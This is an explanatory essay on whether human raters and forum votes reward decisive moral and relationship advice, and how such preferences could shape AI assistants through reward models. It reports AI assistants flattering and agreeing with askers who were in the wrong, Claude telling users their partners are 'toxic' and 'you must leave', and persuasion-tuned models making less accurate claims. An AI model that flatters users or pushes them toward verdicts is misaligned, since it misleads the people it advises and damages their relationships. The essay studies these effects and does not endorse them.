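This finding may not apply to advice about repairing a relationship, because the middle option is not always conciliatory. If the woman's options are to cut her brother off, to call him and say that he hurt her, or to forgive him and say nothing, the middle one favours repair. If the options are silence for a month, a year or the rest of her life, the middle one is a year of silence. A rater who sees only two replies has no middle option, although the contractors who ranked four to nine replies for InstructGPT might have had one.

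Easily stated reasons probably sway raters most when they know little about the situation and when the reasons that come to mind conflict with their first impression. Raters are more likely to favour the middle reply when they see at least three replies, feel torn between two considerations, and expect to be judged by someone whose views they don't know. Raters with detailed instructions have less need to choose a safe reply, because they know what the company wants.

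### What people say about staying and leaving

Research on romantic relationships provides some evidence on whether reasons for repair are harder to state. According to The Conversation's *Should I stay or should I go*, Samantha Joel, Geoff MacDonald and Elizabeth Page-Gould asked more than 400 people who were questioning their own relationships why someone might want to stay or leave. Adams reports in *Should I Stay or Go?* that the answers produced 27 kinds of reason for staying and 23 for leaving. The researchers used these reasons in a questionnaire for a second group, who were deciding whether to end a relationship or marriage. About half of this group had reasons both to stay and to leave.

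These results don't suggest that people struggle to explain why they would stay. The main reasons for staying were emotional intimacy, investment in the relationship, and a sense of obligation. The main reasons for leaving were problems with the partner's personality, a breach of trust, and the partner's withdrawal. Of these, only a breach of trust can be a single event, like the missed birthday. A difficult personality or a gradual withdrawal is as diffuse as the reasons for staying. Married people also cited family responsibilities and practical obstacles to leaving as reasons to stay, and these are easy to name. Another study, summarised by the University of Utah (2018), suggests that some people stay because they think leaving would be bad for their partner.

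The number of reasons people give does not show how easily they thought of them or how convincing a stranger would find them. The researchers also asked about both sides, whereas someone who writes to an assistant in anger may mention only one. Joel observes in Adams's article that outsiders may conclude from a couple's problems that they should break up, while the decision is very hard for the couple. A rater is usually an outsider. The woman might readily explain why her brother matters to her if anyone asked, but her message is about the birthday. In that case the reasons for repair are missing from what the rater reads, even though they are not hard to state.

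Her own view may also depend on when she writes. Joel, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *One foot out the door*, followed couples from day to day in two studies. People who felt torn about their relationship had larger swings in commitment than others. They were more inclined to leave on days when things went badly with their partner, and to stay on days when things went well. If sibling relationships are similar, and if people tend to ask for advice after a bad day, a user might rate "Cut off" highly on the evening of the birthday and prefer "Call" a week later.

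### Asking raters to explain themselves

Annotators sometimes have to explain their ratings in writing. The effect on their choices probably depends on when they write the explanation and who they think will read it. The women in the poster study wrote their reasons before choosing and did not expect to hand them in. A rater who did the same might come to prefer "Cut off", because it states an offence she can repeat as her reason. Simonson's students expected other people to examine their choices. A rater in that position might prefer "Weigh, then call", which acknowledges the woman's anger without ending the relationship, giving a reviewer little to object to. Someone who chooses first and explains afterwards may just look for a justification, in which case the explanation would have little influence on that rating.

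None of these experiments involved rating moral advice, and no published study seems to compare ratings of moral advice with and without a required explanation. We therefore don't know whether asking raters for reasons would make them more likely to favour a harsh verdict or a compromise.

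## What online votes and persuasion studies show

On Reddit's user-run forums, people can vote advice up or down without giving a reason. A comment's score is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. Commentators have treated these scores as a record of the advice people prefer, and developers have used them to train reward models.

### Fifteen years of relationship advice

The best-known analysis covers r/relationship_advice, a forum where strangers advise people on their relationship troubles. George Shao, a computer science student at the University of Waterloo, had noticed a common complaint that the forum now condemned almost every couple who asked for help. According to Pirate Wires' *Is Technology Destroying Marriage?* (2025), he had an AI model sort the most upvoted comments on posts since 2010 by the kind of advice they gave. Advice to break up, set boundaries or get therapy had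 risen sharply, while nearly every other kind had declined, including advice to communicate, compromise or give each other space.

Levkoff, in *Love, Unpacked with Logan*, puts the sample at 1.1 million comments and says more than half of the respondents seem to recommend ending the relationship. Samuel James, reading Shao's chart for an article in Mere Orthodoxy, writes that advice to end the relationship was about four times as common as advice to compromise in 2010, and is about three times as common as advice to communicate today. He also writes that a comment in 2010 was "10% more likely" to suggest ending the relationship than communicating. That could mean a tenth more often or ten percentage points more often, so it is hard to say how much the gap between those two kinds of advice has grown.

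Advice to leave was already the most common kind in 2010. A preference for clear verdicts might help explain that, but it can't easily explain why such advice has become more common since, because people presumably found "leave him" as easy to grasp in 2010 as they do now.

The chart also sorts advice by direction, not by how decisive it is, and the direction is not always clear. Advice to see a therapist has risen too, and a couple might see one to stay together. Boardman, a psychiatrist, suggests in *The Relationship Advice Making us Lonelier* that the forum appeals to people because it gives them "a clean verdict". Levkoff, a relationship expert, similarly thinks that strangers offer clarity in place of nuance. Both may be right, but Shao did not measure how clear the advice was.

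A more important gap for the question of ratings is that Shao looked at the comments readers had voted up but did not compare them with the comments readers ignored. Suppose that 500 of every 1,000 comments advise leaving. If readers paid no attention to the kind of advice when they voted, about half of the most upvoted comments would still advise leaving, and the chart would look the same even though voters had no preference. The votes would suggest that voters favour advice to leave only if that advice were more common among the top comments than among the rest.

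### Other explanations for the trend

People who write to the forum often describe relationships that almost anyone would advise them to end. Pirate Wires mentions a boyfriend who stole money saved for vet bills and another who anonymously bullied his girlfriend online. If such posts have become more common, the top comments would have shifted toward advising breakups even if readers' standards hadn't changed.

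Commenters give the same advice for some ordinary problems, though. A 23-year-old man wrote that he had begun to feel like a parent to his girlfriend of two years, who was anxious and depressed. Pirate Wires reports that every comment advised him to break up with her. One case can't show how often this happens, but the forum does seem to get many problems less serious than theft and abuse. Bryant Zadegan, who had moderated r/relationship_advice for more than five years, told MEL Magazine that far too many posts had an inability to communicate openly in common. Advice to communicate would seem to suit many of those posts.

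Some of the stories may be invented. An essay published by the University of Pennsylvania describes a reader's growing doubts that the forum's posts are real, and other users complain about AI-generated posts designed to attract attention. One of these users parodied such posts with a story about a "kind" fiancé who keeps breaking his partner's wrists. According to Pirate Wires, AI may also have written some of the replies, including one with 14,000 upvotes. Readers who think a story is fictional have little reason to consider what would happen to the couple after a breakup.

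Even true stories can serve as entertainment. *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* (Reagle, 2025) describes podcasts, blogs and video channels that retell posts from the advice forums. One YouTube channel, Mark Narrations, has 168,000 subscribers and 180 million views. In his talk *Dear Internet, Am I the Asshole?*, Reagle gives the example of a woman whose husband watched the channel, recognised their own story and found unkind comments about himself. People who come to a forum through these retellings may be voting for the most satisfying ending.

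The forum's membership has changed as well. Reagle reports that a high-school student created it in 2009, after users of the general forum r/AskReddit had objected to teenage drama. In 2015 some of the forum's moderators took over a little-used forum, r/relationships, to build a more mature alternative. If readers who wanted more careful advice followed them, the original forum would have become harsher even if no one's views had changed. r/AskReddit also stopped accepting questions seeking professional advice in 2013, and by 2022 it had banned requests for personal advice too, which may have sent more people with personal problems to the specialised forums.

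Votes also depend on timing. Early comments have more time to collect votes, and a short verdict takes less time to write than a careful reply. Readers can also see a comment's score before they vote. To test the effect of this, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, gave randomly chosen comments on a news site one artificial upvote as soon as they appeared. The next reader was 32 per cent more likely to upvote the comment, and its final score was 25 per cent higher on average. A short verdict such as "dump him" could therefore reach the top partly because a few early readers liked it.

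The AI model that sorted the comments may have made mistakes, and the accounts of Shao's analysis give no error rate. Some comments, such as "Talk to him, and leave if nothing changes", belong in two categories. Others are jokes, such as "Time to delete the whole boyfriend", a top comment that Pirate Wires quotes. If the model made the same mistakes every year, they would distort the percentages more than the trend. But if commenters now joke more or write less, the mistakes could have changed over time and distorted the trend too.

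Advice to leave may often have been right. Refinery29 (2021) describes a woman it calls Amber, who broke up with her boyfriend of almost three years after posting on Reddit and says that strangers helped her recognise his emotional abuse. Levkoff doubts that commenters have become better at spotting unhealthy relationships. Boardman agrees that some relationships should end, but argues that the forum now also advises people to leave over ordinary friction.

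Research on online forums has not settled whether people prefer decisive, simple moral advice to nuanced advice. PsyPost reports that one team analysed 184,631 posts to r/relationships to compare the problems of men and women, but did not examine the quality of the advice the posters received.

Some evidence suggests that undecided people are too reluctant to make a change. In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2021) invited people facing a hard decision, such as whether to end a relationship or quit a job, to settle it with a coin toss. They made more than 20,000 tosses. People whose coin told them to make a change were more likely to make one, and six months later they were happier than those whose coin told them to carry on as before. Everyone in the experiment was undecided enough to toss a coin, and Levitt asked about the happiness of the person who made the decision, not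 that of any partner they left.

Shao's analysis is therefore good evidence that advice to leave is common and increasingly prominent on one forum, but weak evidence that readers reward advice for being simple or harsh.

### When the asker marks a changed mind

Votes on r/relationship_advice come mostly from onlookers. If the woman in the earlier example posted about her brother, thousands of strangers might vote for "Cut off" without the advice persuading her. It might also persuade her, and she might regret it a year later. Approval, persuasion and a good outcome are separate results, and the forum r/ChangeMyView records persuasion.

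People who post on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum state an opinion, explain why they hold it, and invite others to change their mind. When a reply succeeds, even in part, the poster gives its writer a "delta" and explains what changed. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, used deltas to study which replies persuade people. They collected discussions from 2013 to 2015 and paired each reply that had earned a delta with one that had not, choosing replies to the same post with wording as similar as possible. Because both replies in a pair answered the same post, differences in topic or in how open-minded the posters were could not explain the results.

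Longer replies were more persuasive. Successful replies also tended to use different words from the original post, presumably because they raised points the poster had not considered. Most surprisingly, they contained more hedges, which Tan and colleagues suggest can soften an argument's tone and make it easier to accept.

These findings count against the idea that people respond best to a short, certain verdict. But longer replies have room for more hedges, so length may explain part of the link between hedging and persuasion. People who write longer replies may also have thought harder or know more. Tan and colleagues only observed existing replies, so we can't conclude that adding "perhaps" to a reply would make it more persuasive.

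The forum also differs from an assistant's conversations in ways that could favour careful replies. Posters have to be willing to change their minds, and moderators remove comments that are rude or add nothing to the discussion, so they might remove a 15-word verdict before the poster could reject it. Most posts are also about general opinions, while someone who asks an assistant about her brother has to decide what to do.

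One advantage of a delta over a thumbs-up is that a reply can't win one by flattering the poster or agreeing with their whole view, because it has to change that view. The woman had half decided to cut her brother off, so on r/ChangeMyView "Cut off" could not have won a delta from her, however much she liked it, but "Weigh, then call" could have. For the same reason, deltas can't show how she would choose between a reply that agrees with her and one that doesn't, which is the choice users often make when they rate an assistant.

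### Moral outrage and the other side of the argument

Message sharing provides a different kind of evidence. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) collected about 563,000 Twitter messages about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words from three lists: moral words such as "duty", emotional words such as "fear", and words that were both, such as "hate". Each additional word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20 per cent more shares. Words that were only moral or only emotional had no consistent effect. The messages also spread more within political camps than between them.

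Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*, found that this pattern did not hold reliably in other sets of messages. To show how easily such an analysis can mislead, they counted the letters X, Y and Z and found that the count could also seem to predict sharing. Brady and Van Bavel have since pooled much more data and still find a smaller effect, a little over 10% per word.

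If the effect is real, onlookers might prefer a reply that calls the brother's absence a betrayal. That would be a preference for moral condemnation, which can appear in nuanced advice as well as in a blunt verdict. For example, "What he did was shameful, but call him before you decide" combines condemnation with advice to repair the relationship. Sharing is also a poor measure of approval, because people sometimes share a message to criticise it.

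Persuasion experiments come closer to comparing decisive advice with nuanced advice. Since the 1940s, researchers have compared messages that give only the arguments for a position with messages that also mention the arguments against it. *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (O'Keefe, 1999) combined 107 of these studies, with more than 20,000 participants in total. Overall, the two kinds of message were almost equally persuasive.

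Messages that mentioned and answered opposing arguments were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages, with a correlation of about 0.08. That is roughly the difference between persuading 54 per cent of readers and 46 per cent. Messages that mentioned opposing arguments without answering them were slightly less persuasive than one-sided ones, with a correlation of about −0.05.

"Weigh, then call" follows the more successful pattern. It acknowledges that the woman has reason to be angry, then explains why silence won't help her. O'Keefe's results suggest that this should persuade her at least as well as "Call". "Weigh only" presents both considerations without choosing between them, whereas even the less successful messages in the studies argued for a position. It would therefore probably persuade her less, although an adviser who believes the decision is hers may not be trying to persuade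 her.

Both effects in O'Keefe's review are small. The studies are mostly about advertising, politics and public policy, and they measure whether people moved towards the message's position, not whether they thought it was good advice.

AI models have let researchers repeat this kind of experiment on a much larger scale. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to change the minds of almost 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. They randomly varied the strategy the models were told to follow. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27 per cent more persuasive than models told only to be persuasive. Across the experiments, models that made more checkable claims per conversation also tended to be more persuasive.

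These people did not need a simple message to be persuaded. But a model can list ten facts that all support one side, so making many claims doesn't make its advice nuanced. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, and, as with the overconfident stock advisers, people couldn't easily check the claims. An assistant trained to persuade might therefore give the woman a long list of reasons for its verdict, some of them false, and the length of the list could reassure her.

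### How votes become training data

James argues in Mere Orthodoxy that assistants will repeat Reddit's advice because AI companies rely heavily on its content. That argument is about Reddit's text, which a language model can learn to imitate whether or not anyone voted for it. Votes can influence an assistant separately, through the reward model.

The clearest public example is Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset that Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues built for training reward models. It contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums. Both comments in a pair reply to the same post, and the one with the higher score counts as the preferred reply.

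The team tried to correct for the advantage of early comments by keeping a pair only if the preferred comment was the later one, since its lead couldn't then come from having been visible for longer. One line of the dataset's documentation states the rule in reverse, but the rest supports this version.

This rule may make voters seem fonder of careful replies than they were. If people post short verdicts sooner than careful replies, the rule will discard many of the cases in which a short verdict won, because the winner came first, but keep those in which a careful reply came later and won. Nobody seems to have measured this effect. Its size would depend on how much sooner short replies tend to appear.

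The dataset includes no forums about relationships, such as r/relationship_advice. Ethayarajh's team chose forums where comments had to have some objective basis beyond personal experience. The table lists the forums most likely to contain moral or personal advice, with the two largest forums for comparison.

| Forum | What people ask about | Pairs | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| changemyview | Opinions they are willing to reconsider | 41,646 | 11% |
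| legaladvice | Legal problems | 23,287 | 6% |
| askphilosophy | Philosophy, including ethics | 11,592 | 3% |
| askhr | Problems at work | 9,331 | 2% |
| askengineers | Engineering | 62,888 | 16% |
| askculinary | Cooking | 50,367 | 13% |

A reward model trained on these pairs would learn much more about cooking and engineering than about families. Some legal questions involve relatives, and some workplace questions involve grudges, but readers of those forums presumably want to know what the law or an employer allows. The leaning that Shao found can't have come directly from this dataset.

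The pairs from r/ChangeMyView rank replies by votes and ignore deltas, which posters award to replies that change their minds. If onlookers preferred one reply but another changed the poster's mind, a reward model trained on these pairs would learn to score the onlookers' choice higher. The forum records both votes and deltas, so researchers could check how often they favor different replies, and so how well onlookers' approval indicates that a reply persuaded the poster.

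Other features of the data limit what a reward model can learn from it. Both comments in a pair must have at least one upvote beyond the point that every comment starts with, so replies that readers disliked from the start are missing. The posts are among the most popular on each forum or resemble those that are. Ethayarajh's team also warns, citing the experiment with artificial upvotes, that the scores may differ from how people would vote independently, because voters can see the current score.

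Developers used forum votes before Stanford released its data. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes how Anthropic trained preference models, which do the same job as reward models, on pairs from Reddit, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The models first learned to predict text, then trained on millions of these pairs, and finally trained on thousands or tens of thousands of comparisons chosen for the task at hand. Because good human ratings are expensive, the team wanted to find out whether free web data could reduce the number they needed.

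Training first on forum data helped models with more than about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) learn more from the same number of later comparisons, even when these had little in common with the forum data. The tests included summaries of text and several sets of moral judgements, so votes and edits on unrelated subjects helped the models learn to predict moral labels. This shows that training on forum data can affect how a model later learns about morality, but not that the model picks up the voters' moral views.

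One of the team's results suggests that some of what voters prefer gets lost. The team tried two ways of using each pair. In the first, the model learned to score the preferred comment above the other, as a reward model normally does. In the second, the team attached the labels "good" and "bad" to each comment, and the model learned to score "good" above "bad" for the preferred comment and the reverse for the other. The model then only had to tell good comments from bad ones, without placing them all in a single ranking.

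The second method worked better. Models trained with it were about 5 percentage points more accurate after 500 later comparisons, and about 2 points more accurate after 5,000. Askell and colleagues think that a ranking learned from forum votes often conflicts with the ranking a later task requires, so the model has to unlearn it. If so, a preference for blunt verdicts learned from Reddit might fade once a company trains the model on its own ratings. It might persist if the company's raters shared that preference or if their comparisons rarely involved personal advice. The experiments did not test either possibility. Anthropic never released its Reddit pairs, so outsiders can't count how many came from advice forums.

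The effect of training on votes would also depend on the forum, because communities reward different things. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of two Reddit comments had more net votes, using 19 features such as directness, assertiveness, empathy and length. To teach it to recognise these features, they had a larger model rewrite comments to change one feature while keeping the meaning roughly the same. They then examined which features the model relied on in each of 45 forums. It relied on directness and sarcasm in forums built around conflict, on empathy in support forums, and on how much the commenter said in scholarly forums.

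Directness therefore seems to win votes in some forums but not others, so the same reply to the woman might do well in one and badly in another. The features a model relies on are not necessarily the ones that cause people to vote, although Li and colleagues report that people who checked the results found that the important features tended to go with approval.

Li and colleagues also argue that votes reflect people's real preferences better than paid ratings do, because annotators may choose the answer that makes them look good. They imagine an annotator who recommends the documentary series *Planet Earth* but privately prefers the reality show *Love Island*. Similarly, an annotator might choose "Weigh, then call" because it seems more responsible, then vote for "Cut off" on Reddit. We can't tell from either the rating or the vote which advice that person would want in a quarrel with their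 own brother.

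## How people rate moral and personal advice in experiments

Experimenters can choose both the advice and who rates it. The rater may be the person who asked for the advice or an onlooker reading about a stranger's problem. Some experiments fall in between by asking participants to imagine that a stranger's problem is their own. Most of the experiments below compare AI advice with human advice, or agreement with criticism, so they give only indirect evidence on whether raters prefer decisive advice to nuanced advice.

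### When the advice takes the asker's side

The clearest evidence on what people reward when they ask for advice concerns whether the assistant agrees with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often AI assistants side with the asker and how people rate them when they do (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026).

The team began by testing 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. One test used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided against every poster, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average. In another test, the models endorsed 47 per cent of a set of questionable acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. On general requests for advice,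 human advisers endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39 per cent of the time. The paper gives the models' rate as 48 per cent higher, apparently meaning percentage points, which would make it about 87 per cent.

These figures show which way the models' verdicts leaned, not how often the models gave verdicts. For the Reddit posts, the team told the models to answer only "in the wrong" or "not in the wrong", using the forum's abbreviations. For the general requests, the team counted only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the asker's action. The median model gave such a reply to 885 of 3,027 requests. In its other replies, it either offered advice without judging the asker or took no position.

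Reddit users may also be harsh advisers to compare AI with. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, point out that Reddit users expect one another to be argumentative. They instead used live text chats in which either ChatGPT or another participant advised someone on how much of a possible prize to give to charity. ChatGPT affirmed the person's plan in 87 per cent of chats, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. The difference between AI and human advisers therefore doesn't depend on using Reddit users as the comparison, although planning a donation is less fraught than falling out with a relative.

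Cheng and colleagues next studied how 2,405 people in the United States reacted to being agreed with. In two of their three experiments, 1,605 participants read one of four dilemmas adapted from r/AmITheAsshole and imagined being the poster. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but participants did not know this. Each participant read one reply that either took the poster's side or said the poster was at fault. The researchers also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like in one experiment, and whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it in the other.

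For the third experiment, the team recruited 800 raters who could recall a conflict of their own that resembled one of four examples, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. Each rater discussed the conflict for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. The team instructed the model to treat the rater's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and unacceptable.

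The table shows how much agreement raised or lowered each average, in points. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| What participants rated | Imagined dilemma, tone varied | Imagined dilemma, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
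| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

These differences are all statistically significant. The measure of willingness to repair combined three questions about apologising, doing something to make things better, and changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma, and 75 per cent of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault in it, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received an agreeing reply.

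People discussing their own conflicts reacted less strongly than those imagining someone else's, perhaps because they had already made up their minds about what had happened. Their conflicts were also fairly minor and ambiguous by design, and no one had judged who was at fault. Some of these people may have been in the right, and if so, being less willing to apologise was not necessarily harmful.

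Both replies in these experiments were decisive, so a firmer verdict can't explain why people rated the agreeing replies more highly. The experiments therefore don't show that people prefer decisive advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint with the same title that, for the four dilemmas, they started with GPT-4o replies that told the poster "You are not in the wrong". They then had GPT-4o rewrite these to say "You are in the wrong", keeping its style but using the arguments from a Reddit comment.

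The results support the part of the hypothesis about repairing relationships. If askers reward agreement, and agreement makes people who are at fault less willing to apologise, then ratings will favour advice that discourages repair. But this depends on what the asker already thinks. If a woman missed her brother, for example, the advice to call him would agree with what she already felt.

Agreement may also make advice simpler. The agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss that person's point of view, just as "Cut off" leaves out any reason the brother might have had for staying away. Participants may have liked these replies partly because they were simpler, but Cheng and colleagues did not test this separately.

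Advice can also flatter someone while sounding careful. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* gives the example of a user who had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model called this behaviour "unconventional" and said it seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. The article also reports that participants described the agreeing and the critical AI as objective equally often. Raters who prefer agreement could therefore reward replies that sound nuanced but don't weigh the other side.

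Cheng and colleagues did not test anything like "Weigh, then call", which accepts that the woman is angry but advises against what she is inclined to do. They also left out neutral replies, because they had found that people often took them as quiet agreement. If the woman read "Weigh only" that way, she might like it more than its hedges suggest. Each participant saw only one reply, and someone who saw both might notice that the agreeing reply had ignored the other person.

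### When onlookers compare two answers

People judging advice given to others have repeatedly preferred answers that they also considered more balanced. *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's answers with columnists' answers to 50 questions from ten advice columns, including Dear Abby, Miss Manners and The Ethicist in the New York Times. Each of 402 people read one question with both answers, without knowing who or what had written them. Most found GPT-4's answer more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and better overall.

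ChatGPT's answers averaged 281 words, about twice the columnists' 142, so the team ran a second survey of 400 people with ChatGPT answers that averaged 143 words. The results were the same, so length alone can't explain the preference.

This is evidence against a general dislike of balance, but it does not show that people chose ChatGPT's answers because they were balanced. The same people judged balance and overall quality, and someone who likes an answer may rate it higher on every quality, including balance. The answers also differed in empathy and completeness, and a columnist has to entertain newspaper readers as well as help the person who wrote in. Balanced answers may also have given clear recommendations, as "Weigh, then call" does.

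Part of ChatGPT's advantage may have come from how it wrote. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried to remove this difference. They gave GPT-4 a sample of writing by Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes The Ethicist, and had it answer 20 of the column's dilemmas. Participants who did not know the source found GPT-4's answers and Appiah's about equally useful. When forced to choose, they picked GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time.

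That preference came mainly from members of the public, who chose the AI's answers in 59.6 per cent of comparisons. Business students chose them in 51.3 per cent and a small panel of academics and clergy in 55.5 per cent, but neither result was clearly different from an even split. Raters with training in ethics may want something different from advice than other raters do, but the panel was too small to show whether they do.

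In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 286 American adults read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. Students in an introductory philosophy course had written one passage in each pair, and GPT-4 had written the other. Without knowing this, participants rated GPT-4's passages higher in almost every respect, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness.

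One pair of passages was about holding a man at gunpoint to get money for drugs. The student and GPT-4 both called this wrong without hesitation. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent, hard-working person, while GPT-4 cited the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. The experiment suggests that people like a well-argued verdict, but armed robbery is not a question on which many people need moral advice. GPT-4's passages were also longer, averaging 405 characters to the students' 324.

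All these comparisons used GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. They are more useful as evidence about raters than about current assistants.

Comparisons between human and AI advice can also reflect what raters think of the source. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), mental health clinicians rated GPT-4's advice alongside experts' answers from a Swedish newspaper column. They could not tell which was which, but they gave higher marks to answers they believed an expert had written. In a second study by Meincke and colleagues, before reading any advice, 72.6 per cent of participants said they would prefer a human expert's. In another group, who read both answers with the sources labelled, 53.2 per cent preferred the human's. Raters' opinions of the source matter less in ordinary preference ratings, which usually compare two AI replies.

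Onlookers also lose nothing if a balanced answer leaves the decision open. Howe and colleagues' participants never had to act on the advice they chose. An onlooker might admire "Weigh only" for its fairness, while the woman who has to decide whether to phone her brother might find it useless.

### Higher ratings without more influence

People do not always follow the advice they rate most highly. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested whether moral advice is more effective when it comes with reasons. The study used a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone kills a stranger by pushing them off a bridge into its path.

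The 1,269 participants read a transcript in which someone else asked whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. The answer advised either for or against it. Some participants saw the recommendation followed by several sentences of argument, while others saw the recommendation alone. Half the conditions attributed the answer to ChatGPT and half to "a moral advisor". Participants then judged the same question themselves.

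| Source and direction of advice | Judged pushing right, after advice with reasons | Judged pushing right, after advice without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, in favour of pushing | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT, against pushing | 27% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, in favour of pushing | 75% | 78% |
| Moral advisor, against pushing | 18% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a large difference, but including reasons made no statistically reliable difference. Participants still found the advice more plausible when it included reasons. On a scale from 0 to 6, ChatGPT's advice averaged 3.95 with reasons and 3.29 without, and the moral advisor's averaged 3.76 with reasons and 3.12 without.

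If these ratings had been used to train an assistant, they would have favoured the longer reply with reasons over the bare verdict. That counts against the idea that raters want the shortest possible answer. But both replies were equally decisive, and all the reasons supported the recommendation. The experiment is similar to comparing the full "Call" reply with its opening sentence, "Call him this week". It doesn't test how people react when a reply includes a reason against its recommendation, such as the woman's anger.

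Krügel and colleagues think that people accept almost any advice that gets them out of a dilemma and call it plausible afterwards. They point out that participants who followed the advice found it more plausible when it seemed to come from ChatGPT, although they thought ChatGPT had less moral authority. If they are right, a decisive reply gives people relief that a reply that only weighs the considerations could not. But the experiment did not include a reply without a recommendation or a group that received no advice, so it can't show how much relief people felt or how far the advice changed their minds.

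Maier and colleagues also found a gap between ratings and behaviour, this time among people seeking advice on their own decisions. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some chatted with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The experimenters promised to divide the prize as the winner had chosen.

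Those who chatted with ChatGPT rated its trustworthiness 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.35 for human advisers, and found it more rational and convincing. They also rated it more sycophantic, at 5.68 compared with 4.81, on questions about whether the adviser had agreed with them and reassured them. Yet they planned to give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice. These differences in giving were small enough to be due to chance.

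One reason may be that the advice was similar. When advisers named an amount, ChatGPT suggested £36.70 on average and the human advisers suggested £35.90. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, so it seems to have adapted its advice to the people it was talking to.

ChatGPT was also more decisive, suggesting an amount in 64 per cent of chats, compared with 33 per cent for human advisers. But it also wrote about eight times as many words, offered more facts and gave reasons far more often. The human advisers were strangers recruited online, and some may have made little effort. Any of these differences could explain the higher ratings. Agreement is probably not the whole explanation, because ChatGPT's perceived sycophancy correlated only weakly (0.25) with the perceived quality of its advice.

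Cheng and colleagues' experiment on the source of advice fits this pattern. Participants rated a reply 0.64 points higher in quality when they thought a person had written it, but this belief didn't increase the reply's effect on whether they felt in the right or wanted to make amends. A lower opinion of the adviser therefore didn't make participants less influenced by the advice.

### Ratings before and after people act

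Experiments usually end before anyone has acted on the advice, but records of real conversations sometimes continue long enough to show what happened next. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude that might lead people to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They called this disempowerment and used an AI model to classify each conversation by its potential for disempowerment.

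In the conversations about value judgements, Claude sometimes gave very decisive moral advice. In severe cases involving romantic relationships, it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and gave instructions such as "you must leave" and "block them", without helping users work out what they valued. Users had usually asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and rarely challenged the answer. According to Anthropic, severe cases of this kind occurred in roughly 1 in 2,100 conversations.

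Sharma and colleagues then examined the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users gave to more than 500,000 of their own interactions between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than the average for all rated conversations. This was true whether the potential disempowerment involved false beliefs, value judgements or actions, and it was consistent across subjects.

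When a conversation contained signs that the potential harm had occurred, the share of thumbs-up ratings fell well below average for value judgements and actions. In some conversations, users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then returned to say things like "it wasn't me". Ratings stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, probably because they still believed them.

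The high and low ratings came from different conversations, and each rating covered a whole conversation, so they don't show that the same people changed their ratings after acting. By contrast, Liang and colleagues asked the same shoppers to rate a chatbot before and after they learned what they had bought. Sharma and colleagues also identified harm partly from expressions of regret, so low ratings in those conversations are unsurprising. Someone who left a partner on Claude's advice and was glad of it might never have mentioned it again.

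The high ratings are the closest evidence from real use that users reward firm moral verdicts, including advice to leave. But users had often asked for a verdict, and the one they got often supported their view, so they may have been rewarding agreement or simply an answer to their question. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more balanced reply. Anthropic adds that people who leave feedback may not be typical users and are more likely to rate especially good or bad conversations.

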